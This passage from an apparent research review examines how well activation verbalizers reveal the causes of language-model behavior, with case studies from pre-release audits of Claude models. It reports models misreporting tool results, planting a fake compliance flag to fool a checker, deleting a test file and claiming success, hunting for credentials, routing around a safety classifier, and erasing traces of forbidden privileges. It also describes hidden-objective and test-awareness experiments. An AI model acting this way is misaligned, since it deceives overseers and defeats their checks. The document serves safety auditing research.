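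To measure what the explanations conveyed, Sood trained a simple classifier on their words and pairs of words, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. It could tell which answer the model gave with an AUROC of up to 0.992. Where there were enough cases to measure the direction of the pressure, it scored 0.814 and 0.922. But for whether the pressure had changed the answer, it scored only about 0.6, and knowing the model's answer was just as useful:

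| Kind of pressure | Explanation | Model's answer alone | Probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's biography and preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Claimed survey result | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations described the pressure and the answer, both of which are visible in the conversation, but not the connection between them. The probe did much better on the claimed survey results. Even a probe restricted to one dimension of the activation reached 0.765.

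The classifier's limits explain some of the gap, because it counts words and could miss a connection that depends on how a sentence fits together. The probe also had an advantage because Sood trained it on the activations for exactly this question. It may have predicted the outcome indirectly, for example by detecting a weak preference, since models without strong preferences may be easier to sway.

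The explanations appeared to do much better on another dataset, with AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.920. That dataset has 10,000 rows but only 32 distinct claims, repeated with different users. Sood put all the rows for each claim in either the training or the test data, but with so few claims the classifier can still benefit from similar wording. The models were also swayed in 47% of these cases, compared with 6% to 23% for the survey questions. The models' own written reasoning predicted the outcome nearly as well as the explanations did, so these scores are weak evidence that the NLAs revealed anything beyond that reasoning.

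Sood had planned to use a language model as the judge but first tested whether it could detect an obvious signal. The judge was given pairs of explanations, one from a swayed answer and one from an unswayed answer, and had to pick the one from the swayed answer. Sood planted the same unusual word in every swayed explanation, so always picking the explanation with that word would have given a perfect score. The judge was right only 43.0% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma.

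This is a harsh test, because a judge can't infer influence from an arbitrary word unless it has learned what the word means. When Sood added a sentence that explicitly named the influence, the judge did very well. The result suggests that judges can miss statistical patterns in explanations, which is a reason to give them labeled examples, as Bazzani and Mossing did.

Activation oracles have also performed poorly on this kind of question. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on cases where a user's preference had changed the model's answer. The oracle predicted which of two answers the model was about to give with an AUROC of only 0.55. A probe separated sycophantic answers from others with an AUROC of 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so its AUROC on new data is probably lower.

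### Predicting the effect of a prompt change

Planted hints are a narrow kind of cause of model behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes of unexpected behavior, including many real mistakes, in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to a prompt and has Claude Opus 4.6 look for something odd in them. Opus then investigates the cause by editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how much the behavior changes.

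In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" without changing the rest of the code, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

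The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behavior. They labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into labeled features. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

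| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The results were similar when Qwen3-8B was the target. Letting Opus use the tools more often, or read explanations of more tokens, didn't help either.

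The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked them. Among 479 true claims, the explanations that Opus chose to read stated the causal connection in only three cases. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the conversation already contained nearly all of this information. Adding the clues to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

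The explanations did help in some cases. For the randomNum mistake, the NLA described a random integer "between min and max", which supported the idea that the names caused the mistake. In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The explanations never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. From this omission, Opus correctly predicted that Gemma would still recommend MiniLM even if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language.

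In other cases the explanations were misleading. In one, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Opus had leaned toward the right answer when it saw only the conversation.

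Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81%. The absence of a cause from an explanation therefore isn't good evidence that it played no role.

CHIVE tests whether explanations add anything to a careful reading of the conversation, and it covers only causes that a clean edit can reveal. In an accompanying blog post, Karvonen and colleagues note that investigators often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior. The fabrication test is closer to that use. But a claim about belief often implies a claim about causes. If a model bypassed a restriction while representing the bypass as legitimate, that is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed the restriction otherwise. The researchers recommend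 treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most.

### Why explanations miss causes

The three reasons that Bazzani and Mossing give for missing information correspond to three patterns in their scores. They tracked 12 NLAs over 500 rounds of training. Every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but after that the tests diverged:

| After round 100 | Tests | Suggested reason |
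|---|---|---|
| Kept rising for most of training | Secret words, concepts added by steering | The NLA was still learning to report them |
| Fell | Historical period, mathematical technique | Other information helped reconstruction more |
| Stayed flat | Cause of a wrong answer, age of a blogger | The activation may contain little more |

There is some reason to expect activations to lack information about what caused an answer. Telling whether a hint changed an answer requires knowing what the model would have answered without it. A model that works out its own answer and then follows the hint may represent both answers, and the conflict between them would reveal the hint's effect. If the model only looks for the hint and never works out its own answer, the activation contains no second answer to compare. The information is then in the model's weights, which determine how it would respond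 to a prompt without the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues provide further evidence for this view. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its own behavior, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. They also reversed the roles. If the models could use their own internal states, each should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but neither had an advantage. The result isn't decisive, because an earlier study of the same two models found such an advantage with planted hints, and the broader task of predicting the effects of prompt edits may need more training data.

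Sood's probe results suggest the opposite. For the claimed survey results, the activation contained information that predicted whether the model was swayed, but the explanations left it out. Sood attributes this omission to the training objective and tested the idea by adding a sentence to each explanation stating whether the user's opinion had changed the answer. Reconstruction was no better with a true sentence than with a false one, and both hurt it more than an unrelated sentence did.

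This fits the view that training doesn't reward reporting the cause, but Sood goes too far in concluding that no verbalizer trained this way could recover it. The added sentences were unlike anything the NLA normally writes, and the reconstructor barely responds to most individual claims, even claims about the text. The test also used the dataset with 32 claims, not the survey questions on which the probe had its largest lead. The training objective can't be the whole explanation, because activation oracles, which are trained to answer questions rather than to help a reconstructor, didn't help in CHIVE either.

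Too little training explains the weak results in mathematics better than it explains those on hints. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a single problem and found that all three NLAs reconstructed the activations less accurately than always guessing their average would. An explanation that can't convey which price the model read is unlikely to convey a mistake in dividing by it. A further analysis, in a comment thread on the study, traced much of the Qwen NLA's poor reconstruction across different problems to one constant offset. With the offset removed, the NLA's reconstructions were more accurate than the average for more than three-quarters of the activations, so some of the error may be easy to fix. But its explanations still carried almost no information about the numbers in a problem. Hu and Greenblatt suggest repeating the test with NLAs for the most capable models.

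More of the same training seems unlikely to help with hints, since 400 further rounds made no difference. The most plausible reason is that the activations lack the needed information, at least at the token Bazzani and Mossing chose. For the claimed survey results, however, a probe could read a signal that the explanations failed to convey. Sood proposes adding a direct reward for reporting whether influence changed the answer. If explanations then matched the probe on new questions, the original objective would be the likely cause of the gap between them. The comparison would also need a model trained on the same labels with only the conversation as input, to check that the improvement came from the activations.

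## Errors investigated in audits of Claude models

Unlike researchers in the planted-hint experiments, auditors of a new model usually don't know what might have caused an answer. When the model does something odd, they have to work out why, often from a single conversation. Anthropic has used NLAs for this in safety audits of Claude models before release, and has published several of the investigations in detail.

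### A correct number and a false report

During automated testing, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported surprising tool results. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt told the model that users couldn't see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

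The model's number was right, but its report of the tool was wrong. Checking only the arithmetic would have revealed no error, but the user had false grounds for thinking that the tool had confirmed the answer.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and reverted to that answer instead of using the tool's result. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the misreported answer, not at the tokens before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which calls the verbalizer an activation oracle, quotes two explanations from the token just after "491". One describes the assistant as "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer", and the other as "about to complete a deceptive response".

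Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The timing supports this, because a model computes the activation at a token only after choosing that token. The state described at "491" therefore can't be what made the model write 491. The lack of any earlier mention of deception is weaker evidence, since explanations often leave out things the activation contains. If the researchers are right, the two quoted explanations are misleading when taken literally, because the answer wasn't wrong and "attempting" implies a plan.

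To check the account of a stored answer, the researchers used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others on the way to a particular output. It showed two competing paths:

- A feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result, pushed the model toward 492.
- A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model was still reading the question, pushed it toward 491 and had the stronger effect.

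Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message. It produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which suggests that it represented its own report as doubtful.

The two published accounts differ on how much the explanations contributed to the diagnosis. According to the May 2026 paper, researchers drew a hypothesis from the explanations and confirmed it with the graph. According to the system card from February, features related to bugs and deception prompted the investigation, and the graph revealed the stored answer. The system card cites the explanations only to support the claim that the model recognized the discrepancy afterwards, so they may have contributed less than the paper implies.

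### An answer the model kept writing

While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw a problem it calls "answer thrashing". In one transcript, the model was finding the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and after many attempts to correct itself, it gave 48 as its final answer.

The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer when they used an NLA to investigate. An explanation at a token in the problem statement, before the model had done any working, included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". An attribution graph traced the model's "48" to a feature for saying 48, which was also active during the problem statement. The training records supported this, since the problem was mislabeled and the model had received more reward for answering 48 than 24.

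In this real case, the explanation fits the cause of the error but doesn't indicate that the answer is wrong. It gives the memorized answer roughly the same role as the graph does, but the word "standard" makes the answer sound correct.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they sat drinking vodka.

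The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", which looks like the obvious cue. An explanation at "next" included the phrase "the text opens with Russian", and another at "sitting" described a message "in broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

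They then searched for language names in the explanations of five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language it would switch to appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data because the foreign language appeared so early and with so little reason. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model could have learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight traces of translation. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

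This case is the most convincing because the explanations led to a specific, falsifiable prediction about something outside the conversation. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether those examples caused the behavior.

The case also shows a problem with scoring explanations against the source text. A judge would mark the claim that the text opened with Russian as contradicted, because it didn't, even though that claim was one of the clues that helped solve the case.

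### A false compliance flag and other concealment

Claude Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a training task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway and defined a variable with no effect, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script.

Explanations at this flag's tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Others contained speculation about what a grader would check. The model's written output contained no reasoning about grading.

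Anthropic didn't test whether the states behind these explanations affected what the model wrote. The flag is also visible in the script, so a person or another language model reading the script could easily guess that the flag was meant to fool a checker. The verbalizer may have recovered the variable's name from the activation and produced the same guess.

In a second training case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, and just after the deletion they included "grading will check this". This evidence has the same weakness as in the first case. The idea of grading was already in the text, because the system prompt stated that most of the model's reward depended on the failing tests.

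Sparse autoencoder features gave some evidence that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none that it represented a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the explanations anyway, and suspected that the autoencoder had never learned a suitable feature. That could be true, but the comparison can't reveal a false explanation if disagreement between the methods counts as a fault in the autoencoder.

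Anthropic found further examples in coding sessions with early versions of the model:

| What the model did | Phrase from an explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked | "a secret exfiltration mechanism" | Features for security risks and unsafe code |
| Planned a way around a safety classifier that had blocked a permissions setting | "deferring the flag to the user is the right call" | Features for policy violations and secrecy |
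| Used a configuration file to gain forbidden privileges, then erased the traces | "cleanup to avoid detection" | Features for strategic manipulation, although a comment in the code gave an innocent reason |
| Saw a forbidden answer by accident and submitted it | "I now know the true value is 0.917" | Features for cheating, and written reasoning about how to avoid looking suspicious |

In the second case the two methods seem to disagree, because the features suggest wrongdoing and the explanation suggests the model thought it was doing nothing wrong. Anthropic reconciles them by saying that the features show the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. But only the explanations indicate that the model considered the workaround legitimate, and the features can't confirm that. In the last case the explanations added little because the model's written reasoning already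 showed what it was doing.

Later audits found similar behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while internally representing them as transgressive. It also reports that steering against awareness of a grader changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. The macro case lacked this kind of causal test, although the test doesn't assess the wording of any explanation.

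Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases would be useful for testing whether explanations reveal hidden doubt, especially if compared with matched answers that the model was sure of.

### An audit with a known solution

Individual investigations can't give a success rate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured one using a game with a known solution. The game's target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned a hidden objective partly from made-up research documents.

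The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. After training the target on these documents, its developers taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had to identify as many of the target's odd behaviors as it could and find their root cause. It could talk to the target, and in some conditions it could also read NLA explanations, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search training data. The researchers trained both the NLA and the autoencoder on general text that did not include the made-up documents.

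An audit counted as a success if the final report showed that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using an earlier grading scheme, which the researchers had adapted to give more credit for evidence from the target's internal state, the kind an NLA provides. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs.

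The results depended on what training data the auditor could search:

- With no training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.
- With data from every stage of training, NLAs again raised the success rate.
- With only the pretraining data, which included the made-up documents, searching worked well by itself and NLAs gave no benefit.

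Auditors did better with the pretraining data alone than with all the data. When they had all of it, they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training and searched mainly there. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition.

In a typical successful audit with an NLA, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations across the response. Some explanations attributed the behavior to "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect a behavior to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found.

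The improvement over other tools is large, but most audits still failed. At these rates, someone who ran seven audits could expect about one correct report, and in a real investigation they would have no answer key to identify it.

### Choosing the layer

The NLA in this experiment read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The researchers also trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the usual depth. Explanations from these NLAs often mentioned the target's specific biases but never reward models. The auditors therefore benefited from knowledge of the target that they wouldn't have had with an unfamiliar model. With only the later layer, they might have found the chocolate bias but not its cause.

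The difference between layers suggests that the explanations depended on the activations and not only on the verbalizer's starting weights. Verbalizers for the later layer did not mention reward models, but they probably would have if the weights were the whole explanation, assuming they started from the same ones. However, separately trained verbalizers could differ for other reasons. A more direct test would be to give the successful verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned reward-model biases.

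Performance also varied over NLA training. The researchers tested nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", and counted the terms in the explanations that related to reward models. The count generally rose during training, but it spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. An auditor might therefore get different results from two versions of the same NLA.

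### What selected cases can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their case studies to illustrate what NLA explanations are like, not as a representative sample. The cases show that explanations can contain a correct clue about why a frontier model went wrong, but not how often they do or how often they mislead investigators. In the CHIVE tests, explanations helped in a few individual cases without improving predictions overall.

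The people reading the explanations also knew what had happened in the conversation. A long transcript produces so much explanation text that some phrase in it may fit almost any suspicion. The researchers' rule of looking for repeated themes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A blind test would be more informative. Readers could receive explanations from faulty and normal conversations without seeing the conversations, and write down a diagnosis before anyone ran another check.

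Much of the confidence in these diagnoses comes from other methods. Without the explanations, the attribution graphs would still support the diagnoses of a stored 491 and a memorized 48, and the wrong training label would still explain the 48. The Russian case is stronger evidence for the explanations, because they described the prompt as a translation before the researchers found the translated prompts. In the macro case, the explanations and the flag are almost the only evidence of the model's motive.

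### Hypotheses without an independent check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then testing them with other methods that may require more resources. At the start of an audit, they say, investigators usually have only a vague idea of what went wrong and don't know what to ask. In the Russian case, it's hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led to the same discovery.

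An unprompted statement also carries more weight, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess yes. A verbalizer can still guess from whatever source text it recovers. Because explanations are ordinary text, other AI systems can search and group thousands of them.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best "where it is least needed". Auditors can confirm a suspicion about faulty training data by finding the data. But they most want to detect hidden goals, strategic deception, and a model's belief that it is being tested, and a released model comes with no record of its true motives. The auditing game had a known solution only because researchers had planted the motive. Šekrst and Geld argue that without an independent test, a hypothesis about motive remains unconfirmed indefinitely.

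The objection is a strong reason not to treat an explanation as a finding, but it doesn't rule out testing for a hidden motive. A motive usually implies something about how the model would behave in other circumstances. If Mythos Preview added the false flag to fool a grader, it should add such flags less often when it has good reason to believe that nobody will check the script. Researchers could run the task many times with and without evidence that nobody will check. A clear difference would support the motive, though the model might also behave differently for another reason, such as treating an unchecked task as less formal. The difference also wouldn't show that the state the NLA described was responsible for the flag.

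## Intervention tests of causal faithfulness

When Claude Mythos Preview wrote its false macro flag, the explanations of its activations mentioned a grader, but something else, such as the wording of the task, could have caused both the flag and the mention of a grader. A stronger test would be to weaken the model's representation of the grader. If the explanations are right, the flag should then become less likely.

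*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that features can correlate strongly with a model's answer without being necessary for it. The paper studies GPT-2 small, a small early language model, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with the name that appears only once. Munigety found features that responded very strongly when one particular name was the right answer, so they appeared to store the model's answer. But with 15 of them removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. Removing a feature lowered the preference for its name by 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73, which is equivalent to the odds falling from about 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

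Interventions can also mislead. Removing a state may have no effect because another token carries the same information, as happened in the experiments on Gemma's error detection. A large enough disturbance can change an answer regardless of what the state represents. A good test therefore predicts a particular new output and compares the intervention's effect with the effects of other interventions of the same size.

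Researchers have used interventions in three ways to test explanations. For the claim "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", they would work like this:

| What researchers do | What a success shows about the claim |
|---|---|
| Edit the claim, rebuild the activation and steer the model with the difference | The direction that the reconstructor associates with the edit affects the output |
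| Change the model's state and generate a new explanation | The claim depends on the state it describes |
| Intervene on the model separately and compare the result with the claim | The claim is right about what that intervention does |

### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an NLA explanation z, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activation h:

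Δ = AR(z edited) − AR(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and used the edited version to steer the model at the line-break token only. In one sample, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At steering strengths of α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and used "mouse" and "house" about equally often. The researchers estimated the success rate at about half. Some of the failures were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

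The result is weaker evidence for a plan than it first appears. The researchers acknowledge that the vector might just promote text about mice, since the edited explanation contains the word "mouse". The formula can also produce a larger change than the edit implies. Suppose the two rebuilt activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, but steering at α = 0.5 makes a change of length 0.5, which is 2.5 times as large.

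Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length, avoids this exaggeration. On Opus 4.6, the replacement did not change the rhyme, though it should have if the model's choice of rhyme depended on a plan in that activation. The plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it badly. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was applied to the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An explanation can therefore name the right plan even when the activation it describes isn't the one through which the plan affects the output.

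The second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and when the user asked for a random odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token that closes the reward instructions. They averaged the differences from five explanations, steered at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave more odd numbers than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

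The edit contained no instruction to give an odd number, so this is better evidence that the state affects the choice of number. The random vector rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but not a general effect such as making the model more obedient to the user. An edit stating that odd numbers are penalized would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should not produce more odd numbers. The behavior also depends on small details of the prompt and on the size of the stated reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

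### Editing a prediction of doubt

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used the same method to change how a model reasons. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, writes out its reasoning before answering and often stops to check its work. Vitenko trained an NLA for it whose explanations end by predicting the text to come. At a paragraph break, Vitenko replaced this prediction with a fixed one, either that the model would double-check or that it would continue the solution. After steering once at α = 0.25, Vitenko counted how often the next paragraph opened with a sign of doubt such as "Wait":

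| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its wording suggests, and the random vector did not. But the doubt edit contains "Wait", the kind of word the test counts, so the result is stronger evidence of what the model will write next than of a state of doubt.

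Vitenko also didn't test whether the original explanation was needed. A reconstructor accepts any text, so two handwritten sentences might have produced a similar vector. One of the explanations quotes a sentence that the model never wrote, yet editing explanations of this kind still produced an effective vector. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the rest of an explanation is accurate.

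The unedited explanations did contain signs of doubt before the model expressed it. The word "Wait" appeared in 44% of the explanations taken just before a paragraph that started with "Wait", and in 2% of those taken just before a paragraph with no sign of doubt. But doubt is an unreliable sign of error in this model. In a separate set of 1,000 responses, the model already had the right answer before 43% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and it almost always kept that answer after checking it.

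Vitenko then averaged the edits from a single response into one fixed vector and added it at paragraph breaks throughout the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this shortened responses by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in Qwen models of four sizes. A probe could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to make a check that would fix a wrong answer, but two attempts to make the steering more selective failed to improve the trade-off between length and accuracy, so text edits can control how much a model doubts itself but not whether those doubts are justified.

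### Injecting a concept and asking for a report

Besides editing an explanation to see whether the model changes, as in the tests above, researchers can change the model and check whether the explanation changes to match. Jack Lindsey did this with Claude models' reports about themselves in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

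At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. The publicly deployed models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injected vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions more often. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only nine in 100.

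Lindsey requires a report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. These results show that the detection and the name of the concept were grounded, but not that everything else the model wrote was. For example, the model may have been embellishing when it described an injection as "overly intense".

In a further experiment, a model's report about its intention depended on its earlier internal state, but the explanation it gave was false. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect.

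In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, three models were asked which of ten tokens had received a concept injection, and all of them beat the 10% expected from guessing. Putting the concept's name in the text at that position, with no injection, did not produce the same success, so the models weren't just detecting an out-of-place word. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied any injection in its replies, although the logit lens showed signs of detection in its activations. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. An explainer that reads the activations might therefore detect something the model denies.

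Bazzani and Mossing ran the corresponding test on NLAs, with 58 concepts adapted from Lindsey's. For each concept, they made a vector from 64 pairs of passages and added it to Qwen3-8B's layer-12 activations at every token of 48 unrelated documents. They then let the model continue its computation and had a language model judge whether the NLA explanation mentioned the concept. They discarded the vector for xylophones because it didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. This check is sensible because an explanation that omits a concept isn't wrong if the vector never conveyed it.

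The basic NLA mentioned the concepts more reliably when reading layer 12 or 18 than layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Since the documents were not about the concepts, the explanations must have depended on the injected state. But a mention of bread shows only that the NLA detected bread. The test would not check a further claim in the explanation, such as that the model was planning to recommend a bakery.

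### Explaining the difference between two activations

An investigator may care less about everything in an activation than about what separates it from another one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether NLAs can describe such differences, starting with word analogies. In the classic example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something close to "queen":

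h(king) + h(woman) − h(man) ≈ h(queen)

Across about 30,000 combinations and four models, explanations of the combined activation at the word itself named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. When the activation for "woman" alone never led the NLA to mention "queen", the combined activation still did so 77% to 82% of the time. The NLAs had never trained on such combinations, so this is good evidence that their wording responds sensibly to changes in an activation. The researchers did not put the combined activations back into the target model, so the test does not show what those activations would make the model do.

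The same study subtracted an original model's activations from those of a retrained copy that was hiding a secret word. Explanations of the difference often named the word, most reliably at tokens before the user's question. Activations at those tokens don't depend on what the user asks, so finding the word there suggests a lasting trace of the training rather than the model's processing of the question.

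The method did less well on copies trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing agent had to work out what the training had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Conversations with both models | 1.80 |
| NLA explanations of the differences | 2.67 |
| An activation oracle | 3.18 |
| The Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler tools | 3.55 |

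The NLA explanations usually opened with a label such as "blog-style article", and the agent took these recurring labels for the main finding. After further training with a bonus for naming the right word, more explanations named the secret word in model copies whose secret words were left out of that training. The share that did so rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B.

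Explaining the difference between two activations could help researchers study errors. They could take a question that a model gets wrong only when it contains a misleading hint, and subtract the activation without the hint from the one with it. An explanation of the difference might describe what the hint changed in the model's state. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that this change caused the wrong answer.

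### Changing whether a model thinks it is being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether NLAs reveal that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Such a belief is harder to inject than a concept and can't be observed directly, so they changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations indicated it. Their automatic grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

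- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Among 50 internal coding sessions, two (4%) counted as aware.
- **Steering.** They made a vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
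- **Realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

All three changes had the predicted effect, but artificial-looking prompts could produce much of this pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested. Evaluations tend to look like exams or contrived stories, and rewriting them removes that look, so an NLA that only described a prompt's style would mention tests more often for the originals. Some of the explanations that counted as aware come close to describing only style, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science exam for language models. A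 model can recognize an exam question while believing that a student needs help with it. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone can make a session count as aware.

The steering result answers part of this objection because the prompts stayed the same. But the steering vector came from a prompt about testing, so it may have added the idea of a test rather than the belief that one was happening.

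Researchers could separate style from belief by varying them independently, adding "this is a test, not a real request" or "this is a real request, not a test" to both artificial and realistic prompts. Both statements use the same words, so a mention of testing in the explanation would not show which one the model had been given. If the explanations followed the statement rather than the style, they would at least reflect what the model had been told. Showing that the model believed the statement would also require a change in its behavior.

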